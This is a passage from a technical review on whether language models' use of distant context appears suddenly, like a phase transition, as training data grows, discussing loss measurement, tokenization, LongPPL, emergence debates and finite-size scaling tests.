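The theory's rescaling applies to the loss above the entropy rate, L_n − H_inf, but Cagnetta and colleagues multiply the whole loss by n^γ in their plots. If H_inf is not zero, this adds n^γ × H_inf to each rescaled curve, which grows with n and should separate the curves. The curves still collapse onto one another, which suggests that H_inf is small compared with the plotted losses or that the fitted γ partly compensates for it.

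An invented example shows how γ could do so. Let H_n = 1 + 3/√n bits, so the true exponent is 0.5 and the floor is 1 bit. The entropy falls from 4 bits at n = 1 to 1.75 bits at n = 16. A straight line through these two points on logarithmic axes gives an exponent of 0.30. At n = 4 the line gives 2.65 bits, close to the true value of 2.5, so the fit looks reasonable over this range. With β = 0.88, the predicted exponent for the loss would be 0.17 instead of 0.28.

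Failing to subtract the loss floor also makes the shape of the onset harder to see. Once their slopes line up, the smooth curve in the first table is at most 13 per cent above the step. If the floor makes up half of the loss at the bend, that gap is about 6 per cent of the total loss.

Fitting the floor along with the other parameters does not reliably solve the problem. Qiao and colleagues fitted the loss on tokens that need distant context with a sum of three power laws (in model size, short-context training and long-context training) plus a constant. The best constant was negative, which is impossible for an average loss, so they treat the formula as valid only over a finite range. It still predicted the results of larger models within 2 per cent on average, and did better overall than versions that didn't allow a negative constant. A fitted constant can evidently be useful for prediction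 without being an estimate of the entropy rate.

The entropy rate, H_inf, cancels in the differential loss. The final value of this loss, H_n − H_(n−1), is still unknown, but it determines only the height of the rise. If the curve has clearly levelled off at both ends, the width of the rise can be measured without estimating H_inf.

### Position in the text or truncated context

Researchers can measure L_n by taking the loss at the position in a window that has n tokens before it, or by cutting every context down to n tokens. The two methods agree if windows start at arbitrary points in the text, as they do in the models of Cagnetta and colleagues, because the mixture of text is then the same on average at every position. If windows start at the beginning of documents, the two can differ, because a token's position in the window also reflects how far into the document it is.

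Verma, Tomlin and Klein (2023), in *Revisiting Entropy Rate Constancy in Text*, measured how prediction loss changes with position in news articles. A trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it, did worse further into an article. Its context stayed the same length, so the text itself must have become harder to predict from nearby words. GPT-2's loss, with the whole preceding article as context, fell sharply over the first words. It then rose and levelled off in one English collection, kept declining in *New York Times* articles, and rose slowly before falling in an Arabic newspaper.

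Small choices in preparing the text changed these curves. Verma and colleagues traced the rise in the first collection to giving the model each article's title, which made the first words much easier to predict but hardly helped after 100 words.

Because of such effects, L_500 and L_50 would differ even in a model that ignored everything beyond the last two words, so the baseline for any claim about onset is not zero. The baseline can also move during training. When Verma and colleagues trained GPT-2 further on news, the loss fell most at the beginnings of articles, probably because the model no longer needed context to identify the text as news. This narrows the gap in loss between early and late positions, which could hide improved use of distant context or make it appear later than it did.

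Truncation avoids this by keeping the predicted tokens the same and changing only their context. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) uses a sliding window that gives each token exactly the K tokens before it, except at the start of a document. Moving the window one token at a time requires a separate calculation for every token, so many evaluations move it several tokens at a time, which makes the context length vary. In *Competing Learning in Hybrid Architectures* (2026), the window is nominally 4,096 tokens but moves in steps of 1,024, so a token can have from 4,096 to 5,119 tokens of context.

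At shorter lags, the same shortcut can noticeably blur an onset. With a nominal window of 64 tokens and steps of 16, the context varies from 64 to 79 tokens. On TinyStories, the data thresholds at those two lengths differ by 45 per cent, so even an instantaneous jump would look spread out. Measuring a single lag requires moving the window one token at a time, perhaps on a smaller sample of text.

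### Tokens or characters

A lag of 20 tokens covers a varying number of characters, because tokens vary in length. Suppose that it usually covers between 75 and 105 characters, and that a correlation becomes learnable at a data threshold that depends on its distance in characters. In Shakespeare's text, that threshold grows as the 2.8th power of the distance, so it is 2.6 times as high at 105 characters as at 75. An abrupt change at each character distance would then look gradual at a lag of 20 tokens.

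Average token length is not enough to convert a context length in tokens into one in symbols of text. *Effective Context in Transformers* (Fesharaki, Rami and Tchamkerten, 2026) proposes measuring how much of the original text a window of tokens reliably covers. For several tokenizers on WikiText-103, a window of 128 tokens almost always covered at least three to five times as many symbols of the original text. The paper's guarantee on the loss depends on the windows that cover unusually little text, because those windows miss relevant history.

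They also trained transformers on an artificial source in which each bit depends on the 12 before it. A transformer trained on the raw bits needed a 12-bit window to reach the lowest possible loss. When a tokenizer grouped the bits, shorter windows were enough, and a four-token window came closer to the lowest possible loss as the vocabulary grew. The cutoff is exactly 12 bits, but it is not a fixed number of tokens, because some four-token windows span 12 bits and others do not.

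Splitting symbols into smaller units can change the entropy curve itself. Fesharaki and colleagues give the example of four letters written as 00, 01, 10 and 11. A model that sees the three bits 101 cannot tell whether the next bit starts a new letter or completes the current one, even though those bits include a whole letter. They proved that the best possible loss can be higher after such a split, even when the window covers the same stretch of text. Similarly, a longer context may help a model that reads characters partly by showing it where units begin and end.

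Tokenization can change the exponent β only because the number of characters per token varies. If it were constant, converting lags from tokens to characters would multiply the axis by a constant, which leaves a power law's exponent unchanged. The exponent is 1.4 for Shakespeare at the character level and 0.88 for TinyStories at the token level, but this difference could reflect the corpora as well as the units. Training on one corpus with two tokenizers, with the context cut at the same number of characters, would separate these effects. The unit for dataset size matters much less, since it only shifts the curves along a logarithmic axis.

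### All tokens or only those that need distant context

Distant text barely helps predict most tokens, so even a large, abrupt improvement on the others can be hard to see in the average loss. If one token in fifty depends on distant text and the loss on each such token falls by 3 bits at the same dataset size, the average falls by only 0.06 bits. By comparison, doubling the dataset would lower an average loss of 5 bits by about 0.3 bits, based on the data exponent from Kaplan and colleagues' fits.

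Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, therefore introduced LongPPL, a perplexity calculated only on selected tokens. A strong reference model predicts every token twice, once from the full context and once from a shortened one. A token counts if it passes two tests, for which later studies use these values:

- The full context raises its log-probability by more than 2 nats, which makes it at least 7.4 times as probable.
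- With the full context, its log-probability is above −2 nats, a probability of at least 13.5 per cent.

The second test removes tokens that stay hard to predict. In a retrieval task with known answers, the first test alone classified tokens as answer or non-answer with 85.6 per cent accuracy, and both together reached 98.2 per cent. Fewer than 10 per cent of the tokens in a collection of government reports gained more than 2 nats from long context. Across models, LongPPL on these reports correlated at −0.96 with scores on a long-context benchmark, while ordinary perplexity had almost no correlation with them. *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026) likewise finds that average training loss is a poor indicator of long-context ability, both in pretraining and in further training to extend the context.

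The reference model selects the tokens once, so every model is tested on the same set. This set includes tokens whose distant context a weaker model has not yet learned to use. The dependency lengths of Wang and colleagues may leave those tokens out.

The cut-offs still affect the result. *Short-Context Dominance* (2025) identifies such tokens by the change in probability instead of log-probability. A token that goes from 50 to 90 per cent gains a lot by that measure, but LongPPL excludes it because its log-probability rises by only 0.6 nats. LongPPL therefore selects tokens with large log-probability gains, and their onset may be sharper or earlier than that of the many tokens with small gains.

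Using few tokens also makes the measurement noisier. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) finds that LongPPL sometimes spikes to extreme values on texts with fewer than ten selected tokens, and skips those texts. *Competing Learning in Hybrid Architectures* pools the losses of all selected tokens before taking the exponential, which keeps a single text with few selected tokens from dominating the result. Plotting the average loss without the exponential is better still for studying an onset.

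*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) argues that selecting better tokens doesn't remove every problem, because perplexity tends to favour less confident models, especially in long contexts. This bias matters more for ranking models than for finding when longer-context prediction begins, but loss could change during training because the model becomes more confident, even if it still uses the same tokens.

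No jump has appeared in LongPPL so far. Qiao and colleagues found that its logarithm falls smoothly as long-context training increases, in line with a power law. So dilution by irrelevant tokens is not the only reason that gains from long context look gradual. But their measurement still averages over many tokens and combines all distances beyond about 4,000 tokens. The amount of long-context training also varied only fivefold for each model, so they would have missed an onset before the smallest amount.

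### Constant width or constant ratio?

Even with a clean curve for every lag, the conclusion depends on how we compare the curves' widths. The scaling theory and the token-level study make incompatible assumptions about this. In the theory, if all lags share one f, each rise spans the same ratio of dataset sizes. The smooth curve x^δ/(1 + x^δ) is exactly a sigmoid in the logarithm of P, with steepness δ.

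Wang and colleagues instead fit their sigmoids as functions of steps or tokens, not their logarithms. They shift the shared pulse without stretching it, so all rises have the same typical width in steps or tokens, wherever they occur.

The assumptions can agree at one dataset size and differ greatly elsewhere. This example matches them at 10 billion tokens and gives the range over which the benefit goes from 10 to 90 per cent, in billions of tokens:

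| Centre of the rise | Constant width | Ratio of the ends | Constant ratio | Ratio of the ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 to 5 | 5 | 2.4 to 3.7 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 8 to 12 | 1.5 | 8.2 to 12.2 | 1.5 |
| 50 | 48 to 52 | 1.08 | 41 to 61 | 1.5 |

Longer lags have larger thresholds, so if the rise had the same width at every lag, its width relative to the threshold would keep shrinking as the lag grew, as a phase transition in the lag requires. A researcher who assumes a particular shape for the rise when fitting the data has partly decided whether the change is sharp or gradual.

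The evidence for constant width comes mainly from measurements over training steps. In the arithmetic experiment of Wang and colleagues, the fitted steepness showed no strong trend with learning time. After they aligned the pulses for different learning times, a single shape accounted for 86 per cent of the variation. The similar pulse shapes on real text also suggest a constant width. But these results come from single runs, so they don't show how wide the rise would be across models trained on different amounts of text.

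Cosine similarity is also not very sensitive to differences in pulse width. Wang and colleagues used it to compare the average pulses for different types of text, and found similarities of at least 0.999. Two bell-shaped (Gaussian) pulses have a similarity of 0.99 when one is 20 per cent wider than the other, and 0.89 when one is twice as wide.

Averaging over runs could bias the comparison in the other direction. When Wang and colleagues trained on two mixtures of easy and hard arithmetic problems, the order in which the model learned individual problems correlated at 0.87 between the runs, with more disagreement on problems learned later. If late changes generally vary more in timing, averaging will widen them most, and rises of constant width could appear to widen with dataset size.

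We can test whether the rises have a constant width or a constant ratio of width to centre by plotting width against centre on logarithmic axes. If the width is constant, the points fall on a flat line, and the steepness λ in the sigmoid fits is the same for early and late tokens. If the ratio is constant, the line has slope 1, and λ is inversely proportional to the learning time τ. We could already run this test for training steps with the released token trajectories.

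Distinguishing a sharp change from a gradual one as dataset size increases would require training new models. The dataset sizes would have to cover perhaps a hundredfold range, each about 1.2 times the last, with the differential loss at each lag measured on the same tokens. That is about 26 sizes, or 78 models with three random seeds per size. Wang and colleagues ran 50 models for their data experiment.

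## How have claims of a phase transition in next-token prediction been tested?

The dispute over sudden learning in language models began with test scores. In 2022, Wei and colleagues called abilities emergent when small models perform no better than chance and models above a certain scale do much better. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), these abilities included multi-step reasoning and translation from a few examples. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that all-or-nothing scoring can create such jumps because it gives no credit for nearly right answers.

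Suppose that the correct answer to a question is ten tokens long, and that a model's accuracy on each token rises by about ten points with every doubling of scale. If errors on different tokens are independent, the chance of getting the whole answer right is the accuracy per token raised to the tenth power:

| Scale | Accuracy per token | Whole answer right | Loss per token (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
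| 1 | 50% | 0.1% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 60% | 0.6% | 0.74 |
| 4 | 70% | 2.8% | 0.51 |
| 8 | 80% | 10.7% | 0.32 |
| 16 | 90% | 34.9% | 0.15 |
| 32 | 99% | 90.4% | 0.01 |

The score for whole answers rises 11 points over the first three doublings and 80 over the last two, although accuracy on individual tokens never changes suddenly. The last column is calculated by assuming that the model gives each correct token a probability equal to its per-token accuracy.

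This objection does not apply to cross-entropy, which has no cut-off. The loss on the whole answer is the sum of its tokens' losses, so here it falls steadily from 10 bits to about 0.1. If the loss on a token drops suddenly, the probability the model assigns to that token must have risen suddenly.

Cross-entropy is still usually averaged over many tokens, and averaging can hide jumps that happen at different times. Zhao warns in his monograph that it can also create a bend. Suppose the loss on the easy half of the test tokens rises steadily from 2 to 3 bits and levels off halfway through, while the loss on the hard half falls steadily from 6 to 4 bits. The average stays at 4 bits until the halfway point and then starts to fall. Someone who saw only the average might conclude that the model had suddenly begun to learn.

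### Where the dispute stands

Neither side now claims that every reported jump has the same cause. Zhao concludes that scoring methods and mixtures of tasks partly explain many of them, but that some are real. Barez and colleagues largely agree, and note that sharp changes also appear in continuous scores, in the loss on single examples and inside networks. Zhao and colleagues cite the sceptics' own count, in which 8 per cent of the tasks with the most abrupt gains in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, still showed abrupt gains under other metrics.

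The best recent evidence for real jumps comes from *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. It tracks the probability that Pythia models gave to the correct next token in tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence. In individual runs, this probability stayed very low, then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints. When the experimenters took the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the later checkpoint and imposed them on the earlier one, the earlier checkpoint gained most of the improvement.

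The intervention is more convincing than the curves, because the curves plot probability, which can also exaggerate a jump. If the loss on a token falls by 1 bit per checkpoint, from 10 bits to zero, its probability takes seven checkpoints to rise from 0.1 to 12.5 per cent and only three more to reach 100 per cent. Plotting the loss would show a steady decline instead.

*What do Language Models Learn and When?* compares the order in which models learn 91 simple tasks, scored by exact match, but does not try to measure how sharply they improve. The order was similar across models when a task counted as learned at a fixed accuracy, but not when it counted as learned at a set fraction of the model's own best score. Even the order of learning can therefore depend on how "learned" is defined.

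### What a test has to show

A claim of a phase transition must specify an observable (the quantity measured) and a control parameter (the quantity varied). *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) uses the training epoch as its control parameter, and its observables include the number of different words in the model's output and their length. Several of these measures changed together, which makes the effect less likely to be an artifact of any one measure. But the evidence comes from a single model size, 3.6 million parameters, so it cannot show whether the change gets sharper as model size increases.

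Physicists test for sharpening with finite-size scaling. They measure the same curve in systems of several sizes and check whether all the curves fit one formula:

A ≈ F((λ − λ_c) × s^(1/ν))

Here A is the observable, λ the control parameter, λ_c its critical value and s the size of the system. F is a fixed curve, and the exponent ν determines how quickly the transition narrows as s grows. The transition's width is proportional to s^(−1/ν), so with ν = 2, a system 100 times as large has a transition a tenth as wide. Small systems deviate from the formula, so Zhao includes a correction that fades as s grows.

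Comparing two model sizes is not enough to distinguish a sharp transition from a smooth change. *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) uses the language of phase transitions to describe a difference between models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, but acknowledges that its data cannot show which of the two occurred.

The onset curve from the first section allows a simple version of the test for the use of context. A larger δ means a narrower rise, so a phase transition in the lag would require δ to keep growing as the lag increases. If δ levelled off at 2, the rise from 10 to 90 per cent of the benefit would take a ninefold increase in data at every longer lag, and the change would be a crossover rather than a phase transition.

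The spread between training runs gives further evidence. Near a continuous transition, random fluctuations become unusually large. Near a first-order transition, where a system jumps from one state to another, some runs will be in each state. Suppose the full benefit of lag 20 is 0.02 bits, and 20 runs on the same amount of data average 0.01 bits. Ten runs with the full benefit and ten with none would suggest a jump, while 20 runs close to 0.01 bits would suggest gradual learning.

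Zhao and colleagues checked for such clusters with Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a set of results departs from the closest distribution with a single peak. By this test, the clusters in the loss from their multiple-choice experiment were very unlikely to be due to chance. Some clusters appeared in the loss but not in accuracy, especially among models with low scores. By contrast, the distribution of ordinary training loss across 80 runs had one smooth peak.

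Clusters alone are not enough to establish a transition, because they can persist well away from one. Zhao and colleagues also trained small transformers to turn statements into questions. The examples fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler rule based on word order, while other sentences in the training data favoured one rule or the other. Some runs learned the correct rule and others learned the simpler one, both when 10 per cent of these other sentences favoured the correct rule and when all of them did. In a first-order transition, the range where both outcomes occur should shrink as the system grows.

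Finally, something inside the network should change at the same point and cause the improvement. Zhao asks for evidence that the ability disappears when experimenters disable a particular component and returns when they restore it, and for a simplified theory that predicts the threshold.

The mechanism may develop gradually even when the behaviour jumps. Barez and colleagues give the example of grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples early but starts to answer new ones correctly only much later. In networks learning modular addition (where numbers wrap around, as on a clock), the circuit that handles new examples grows throughout this delay, and test accuracy jumps when it takes over from memorisation. Finding the mechanism can therefore confirm that a jump is not just an effect of how the model is scored, but it does not show that the learning was sudden.

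### Is there a critical amount of data?

Four studies come closest to testing for a phase transition in how models learn language, or in language itself: *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective* (Zhu, Fu and colleagues, 2024); *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2025); *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026); and *Phase structure of the Random Language Model* (Giorlandino, De Giuli and Goldt, 2026). Only the first varies dataset size separately from training steps.

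| Study | Control parameter | Is it dataset size? | Main observable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Number of training examples | Yes | Test accuracy |
| Lubana and colleagues | Training on fresh sentences | Data and steps grow together | Scores on language tasks |
| Song and colleagues | Training step | No | Geometry of activations |
| Giorlandino and colleagues | Temperature of a grammar | No | Entropy of the text |

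Zhu and colleagues define the critical data size as the smallest number of examples with which a model both fits its training data and reaches a chosen accuracy on new examples. They first trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, a task with 12,769 possible questions. With 1,000 or 1,500 examples, the model memorised them but got fewer than half of the new questions right. With about 2,000, it memorised the examples within 500 steps and reached 100 per cent on new questions after about 3,500. With much more data, it did both in about 500 steps. This peak in training time may be a sign of a phase transition, since physical systems also take longest to settle near one.

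Zhu and colleagues found a smoother change on language. They trained a similar model to classify film reviews, starting from weights ten times their usual size to induce grokking. Test accuracy rose gradually from about 67 to about 80 per cent as they added data. On Yelp reviews, cutting the training set to a tenth of its size lowered performance by only about 5 per cent. They suggest that larger datasets and more complicated tasks make the change less abrupt.

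Zhu and colleagues define the critical data size as the dataset size at which a model reaches a chosen accuracy. This definition cannot distinguish an abrupt change from a gradual one, because a gradually rising curve also reaches that accuracy at some point. Suppose that accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of dataset size, from 60 to 90 per cent over a hundredfold increase in data. The critical size is then 10 times the smallest dataset if the target is 75 per cent, and about 22 times if it is 80 per cent. Zhu and colleagues also found that larger models had a larger critical size, which means that the change occurs at a larger dataset size but does not show how abrupt it is.

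Classifying reviews is also a very different task from predicting the next token. Barez and colleagues point out that grokking experiments differ from language-model pretraining in dataset size, weight decay and the number of passes over the data. They add that existing studies have not shown that the numerical results carry over.

### Many abilities at once

Lubana and colleagues trained a GPT-style model on an artificial language with grammatical rules and restrictions on which words can go together, so that a man can walk but a telephone cannot. The language has 900 entities and 18,000 properties, divided equally into ten classes, and each entity has 15 per cent of the properties of its class. The model had to produce valid sentences, unscramble shuffled ones and write sentences containing given words.

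Some researchers count a sudden gain as emergence only if several tasks improve together and the model learns some general regularity of the data at the same time. In their experiments, performance on the narrower tasks began to rise suddenly once the model had learned the data's grammar and restrictions. They tracked several scores, including accuracy per token, to guard against jumps created by all-or-nothing scoring.

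The explanation uses percolation, a standard example of a phase transition. If we add links between points at random, the points form only small clusters at first. Past a critical number of links, one giant cluster connects a large share of the points. In the artificial language, the points are entities and properties, and a link is a pairing that the model has learned.

Each class has 90 entities and 1,800 properties, which allows 162,000 pairings. By the textbook formula for random links between two groups, a giant cluster appears at about √(90 × 1,800) ≈ 400 links. Quadrupling the number of properties would double the number of links needed. The transition sharpens as the number of points grows and becomes exact in the infinite limit, so percolation meets this requirement for a phase transition.

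Lubana and colleagues report that their percolation model predicts how the jump moves when they change the structure of the language. This is good evidence for the explanation, because the model has to predict the jump's location correctly in languages with different properties. Whether the jump sharpens in the networks themselves is a separate question. To test that, we would compare learning curves from languages of increasing size and see whether the rise takes up a smaller and smaller share of the training data.

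### A jump between two checkpoints

Song and colleagues measured the activations of Pythia-1.4B during training. For each of 96 long documents, they measured how easily the document's activations could be distinguished from those of other documents, and in how many directions they varied within the document. They used these two measurements to plot each layer on a two-dimensional map. In all eight fully trained models, the deeper layers were in a small central region of this map. In most of the 156 untrained networks, the deeper layers moved away from that region.

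In Pythia-1.4B, the share of deep-layer measurements inside the central region rose from almost zero at step 256 (roughly 0.5 billion tokens) to the vast majority at step 512 (roughly 1.1 billion). A rise from 10 to 90 per cent while the training data doubled would be steep, corresponding to a δ of about 6 on the onset curve. However, these were neighbouring checkpoints, so the shape of the rise between them is unknown.

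Schaeffer and colleagues' objection also applies to the share, because it counts how many measurements lie inside a boundary. If they all drift steadily across the boundary at about the same time, the share jumps. Song and colleagues' second measure, how far each layer's movement on the map continues that of the previous layer, does not depend on the boundary in this way. It fell abruptly to near zero in the same interval. A third measure, of whether nearby paths through the layers converge, became positive without a jump.

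The evidence for a phase transition is limited to one training run of one model. Song and colleagues expect the border between their two phases to narrow in deeper networks, so testing deeper networks would show whether the transition sharpens. Repeating the run with other random seeds would show how much the timing of the transition varies.

They do not identify a mechanism, but copying heads are a candidate. The formula from Aoyama and colleagues predicts that these heads begin to form at about step 390 in Pythia, which trains on 1,024 windows of 2,048 tokens per update. The match in timing is only suggestive, since many other things change early in training. To establish the connection, experimenters would have to delay the formation of the heads and see whether the change in geometry also comes later.

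### A transition in the text itself

In the Random Language Model, the transitions occur in text generated by a random grammar, not in a network as it learns. The grammar has N hidden symbols and rules that replace one hidden symbol with two others, and each rule has a random weight. At a high temperature, the weights are nearly equal and the text is close to random. As the temperature falls, the weights become more unequal until a few rules dominate and the text becomes structured. Earlier simulations showed that entropy fell with temperature, but left open whether there was a true phase transition.

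Giorlandino and colleagues settled this by letting N grow while lowering the temperature, so that x, the temperature multiplied by log N, stays fixed. In this limit they found transitions at three values of x:

- At x = 1, symbols that come from the same parent start to be correlated.
- At x = 1/2, some symbols become more common than others.
- At x = 1/8, the use of rules freezes, and the entropy per symbol drops from a value that grows with log N to one that does not.

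The first two values differ because they depend on sums with different numbers of terms. The probability of a pair of symbols is a sum over N possible parents, while the probability of a single symbol is a sum over N² combinations of parent and sibling. A sum with more terms can average out larger differences between the weights, so single symbols stay equally common down to a lower temperature.

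At any finite number of hidden symbols N, these transitions appear as smooth crossovers, and they sharpen very slowly as N grows because N enters only through its logarithm. Doubling log N from its value at N = 40, one of the simulated sizes, takes 1,600 hidden symbols, and doubling it again takes 2.56 million. Smooth curves from a few sizes therefore cannot rule out a phase transition in the limit of infinite N. But if the transition becomes sharp only at enormous sizes, the systems people build will still change gradually.

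Giorlandino and colleagues also compared their theory with Scheibner and colleagues' measurements on OLMo 2. After they adjusted two constants, the predicted fall in loss with context length matched the data for contexts longer than about 130 tokens. This comparison uses a model that has finished training, so it concerns how much distant text can help prediction, not how much training data a model needs before that text helps.

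### What has been checked for a single lag?

Testing for a phase transition at a single lag means measuring how the differential loss changes with dataset size. Cagnetta and colleagues varied the dataset size on real text, but they compared n-gram losses, which pool many lags.

No one has tested on real text whether the rise sharpens at longer lags. The collapse of the n-gram curves is only a rough check, because even if δ increased from 1 at short lags to 4 at long ones, the curves would separate by only about a tenth at the bend. Cagnetta and Wyart compared the shape of the steps in the Random Hierarchy Model as the number of rules per symbol grew, and the steps did not narrow, but they did not make the same comparison as the lag grew.

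*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* contains the closest experiment that varies how far back the useful tokens are, but it uses artificial data and plots loss against training steps. Each sequence describes successive rows of coloured cells, and each new cell depends on three neighbouring cells in the row before. Lengthening the rows from 4 to 256 cells moves these useful tokens from about 4 to about 256 places back. The loss fell smoothly with short rows, but with long rows it plateaued and then dropped suddenly.

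The paper measures the length of the plateau, not the width of the drop, so it does not establish sharpening, although the result looks like it. The batches also contained fewer sequences when the rows were longer. When the experimenters pushed attention towards the correct cells, the plateau shrank to about 100 steps at every row length. The delay therefore came from finding the right positions, and the experiment does not show how much data each lag requires.

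Nobody appears to have tested for growing fluctuations or clusters at a single lag. Zhao and colleagues found a single peak in ordinary training loss, but this does not rule them out, because the effect would be too small to see there. If half the runs had the full 0.02 bits of benefit from lag 20 and half had none, the two groups' average training losses would differ by at most 0.02 bits.

The evidence for a mechanism also comes only from artificial tasks and copying. In the Random Hierarchy Model, networks began to represent hidden symbols at about the dataset sizes where the theory predicts that longer context becomes useful. To find a mechanism in ordinary text, experimenters would need to identify what changes between models trained just below and just above a lag's threshold. They could not simply transfer attention patterns, as in the Pythia experiments, because attention heads in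 separately trained models do not correspond.

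## Does the pattern hold for contexts of thousands of tokens?

The dataset-size experiments on real text reach a horizon of only a few tens of tokens, while many models now accept contexts of many thousands. For longer contexts, the evidence comes from finished models, single training runs and comparisons of training window lengths. Kaplan and colleagues found that, in a model of fixed size, the loss on a token falls roughly as a power law in its position within a 1,024-token window. They suggested that this might be due to power-law correlations in language or to a general feature of the architecture and optimisation.

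### Code length out to 10,000 characters

Scheibner and colleagues used longer windows of 4,096 tokens, or nearly 20,000 characters. To compare models with different tokenizers, they measured code length, which is the loss converted to bits per character. They tested three public models, OLMo 2 and Llama 3.2 (about 1 billion parameters each) and Qwen3 (8 billion), and a fourth that they trained themselves, with 1.7 billion parameters and a window of 2,048 tokens. The main test text was C4, a large collection of filtered web pages, and each curve averages 30,000 samples.

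The loss was still falling at about 10,000 characters in all four models. Beyond 1,000 characters, the results for the three released models agreed almost perfectly, which suggests that the curve mostly reflects the text. The results differed much more below 100 characters.

The fourth model was trained on about 28 billion tokens, roughly 140 times fewer than OLMo 2. Its code length was higher and fell a little more slowly at long range, but it kept falling. Training on far less text therefore weakened the use of distant context without producing a visible cutoff. The comparison is crude because the two models also differ in size, data and training recipe.

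As the context grows, the model predicts the next token with near certainty in a growing share of cases, and its uncertainty about the other tokens slowly declines. Each change accounts for about half of the average gain from long context. Repeated names and phrases could explain the near-certain predictions, though Scheibner and colleagues do not identify the tokens involved.

### One model followed through training

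Scheibner and colleagues measured code length at roughly equal intervals in the training of their own model. It quickly came close to its final value at short contexts but improved much more slowly at long ones. They conclude that the model gradually learns to exploit longer and longer dependencies.

The slow improvement is probably separate from the copying jump. For this batch and window size, Aoyama and colleagues' formula predicts that copying heads start to form after about 370 million tokens, just over 1 per cent of the run. If so, later checkpoints show what the model learned after it could copy.

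It is less clear that the model learned to use text thousands of characters back later than text hundreds of characters back. Code length at 9,000 characters has further to fall because it includes the benefit of all the nearer text. In a hypothetical example, text from 100 to 1,000 characters back eventually saves 0.10 bits, and text from 1,000 to 9,000 characters back saves another 0.04. If the model has realised half of each benefit, it still has 0.05 bits to gain at 1,000 characters and 0.07 at 9,000, so the longer context looks further behind even though both ranges are progressing at the same pace. To compare their progress, we would have to divide the gain from each range by its final value.

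This is also a single run on a cosine schedule, so some of the late improvement may come from the falling learning rate rather than the additional training data.

### Distant correlations that hardly fade

Scheibner and colleagues also measured correlations in the text without a language model. They took pairs of characters a distance d apart and calculated their mutual information, which is how many bits one character reveals about the other. With 93 different characters and about a billion pairs, the sampling error is around 0.00001 bits.

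Most of the correlation between characters disappears within 5 to 10 characters, but a weak correlation persists over thousands. In C4, the mutual information between characters a distance d apart falls as d^(−0.12) over at least a hundredfold range of distances, so characters ten times further apart share only 24 per cent less information. In Wikipedia, the mutual information is smaller and falls more steeply beyond about 1,000 characters.

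Scheibner and colleagues do not extend this result to data thresholds, so what follows is an inference. When correlations are weak, mutual information is proportional to the square of their strength. In the two-token language used earlier to explain sampling noise, an ε of 0.02 gives about 0.0003 bits, and halving ε leaves a quarter of that. If mutual information falls as d^(−0.12), correlation strength falls as d^(−0.06), which makes the exponent β about 0.06. Under the signal-to-noise rule, the data threshold then grows as d^(2β), or about d^0.12.

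| Distance multiplied by | Threshold multiplied by, TinyStories (β = 0.88) | Threshold multiplied by, C4 at long range (β ≈ 0.06) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.4 | 1.09 |
| 10 | 58 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 3,300 | 1.7 |

On this estimate, correlations at 100 and 10,000 characters, or roughly 20 and 2,100 tokens, become detectable at almost the same dataset size. If the benefit from each lag appeared abruptly, the benefits across this whole range would appear within a 1.7-fold increase in training text. If each benefit instead followed the smooth onset curve x/(1 + x), a model with half the benefit at 100 characters would have 37 per cent of the benefit at 10,000, compared with 0.03 per cent under the TinyStories exponent.

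The formula for the loss predicts an exponent of γ/(2β) as long as models learn quickly within their horizon. Even if γ were as low as in TinyStories, the exponent would be about 2.7, so the predicted loss would fall much faster than the 1/P rate at which a learner normally refines its estimates. Learning within the horizon would then be the slower process and would set the rate, so a growing horizon would no longer explain why more text helps at these distances.

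The estimate has several weak points. Mutual information adds up every pattern linking two characters, but the threshold depends only on the strongest one. The estimate also uses characters rather than tokens, and correlations between letters may come from spelling or formatting. The C4 measurement used only texts of at least 37,000 characters, which are unusually long for web pages. Wikipedia's correlations drop faster beyond 1,000 characters, so its thresholds would be more spread out.

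### Why does learning still look gradual?

Thresholds that are close together should produce a fairly sudden gain from distant text, but the training curves show a slow one. One explanation is that distant correlations mostly reflect features shared across a whole document.

Suppose that digits make up 2 per cent of the characters in half of all documents and 10 per cent in the other half, and that characters within a document are otherwise independent. Knowing whether one character is a digit then gives about 0.0005 bits of information about whether another is. This correlation is the same at every lag, so the threshold is too. But a reader who has seen the last few hundred characters already knows which kind of document it is, so characters further back add almost nothing to the prediction.

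If every document has its own frequency for some word, a model that estimates that frequency from K tokens has an excess loss of about 1/(2K) nats once K is large. The K-th token back therefore improves prediction by about 1/(2K²) nats, which is 10,000 times less at lag 10,000 than at lag 100. The correlation is just as easy to detect at lag 10,000 as at lag 100, but detecting it hardly changes the loss.

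Scheibner and colleagues discuss a shared variable of this kind but see a problem with its simplest version, in which a document is a bag of words drawn at random from its topic. Code length shows no plateau in some corpora, so words drawn from a known bag would have to carry less than half a bit per character. It is also hard to explain why some tokens become nearly certain, because knowing the topic should make many words slightly more likely rather than a few almost certain.

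The gain could also be gradual because some patterns are harder to learn than others. A pattern a tenth as strong as the strongest one takes 100 times as much text to learn. If the useful patterns at each long lag span that range of strengths, the gain would be spread over a hundredfold increase in data, even though the thresholds for different lags are nearly the same. Predictions at lags 100 and 2,000 should then improve in parallel, whereas the original horizon theory predicts that they improve one after the other.

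Finally, the text may contain enough evidence long before the model learns to use it, as happens during the attention plateaus on artificial tasks. The three-run comparison proposed earlier for lag 20 would test this at longer lags. To test the shared-topic explanation, experimenters could shuffle the distant words, which removes their order but keeps the topic, and measure how much of the benefit remains.

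### A hidden grammar for each document

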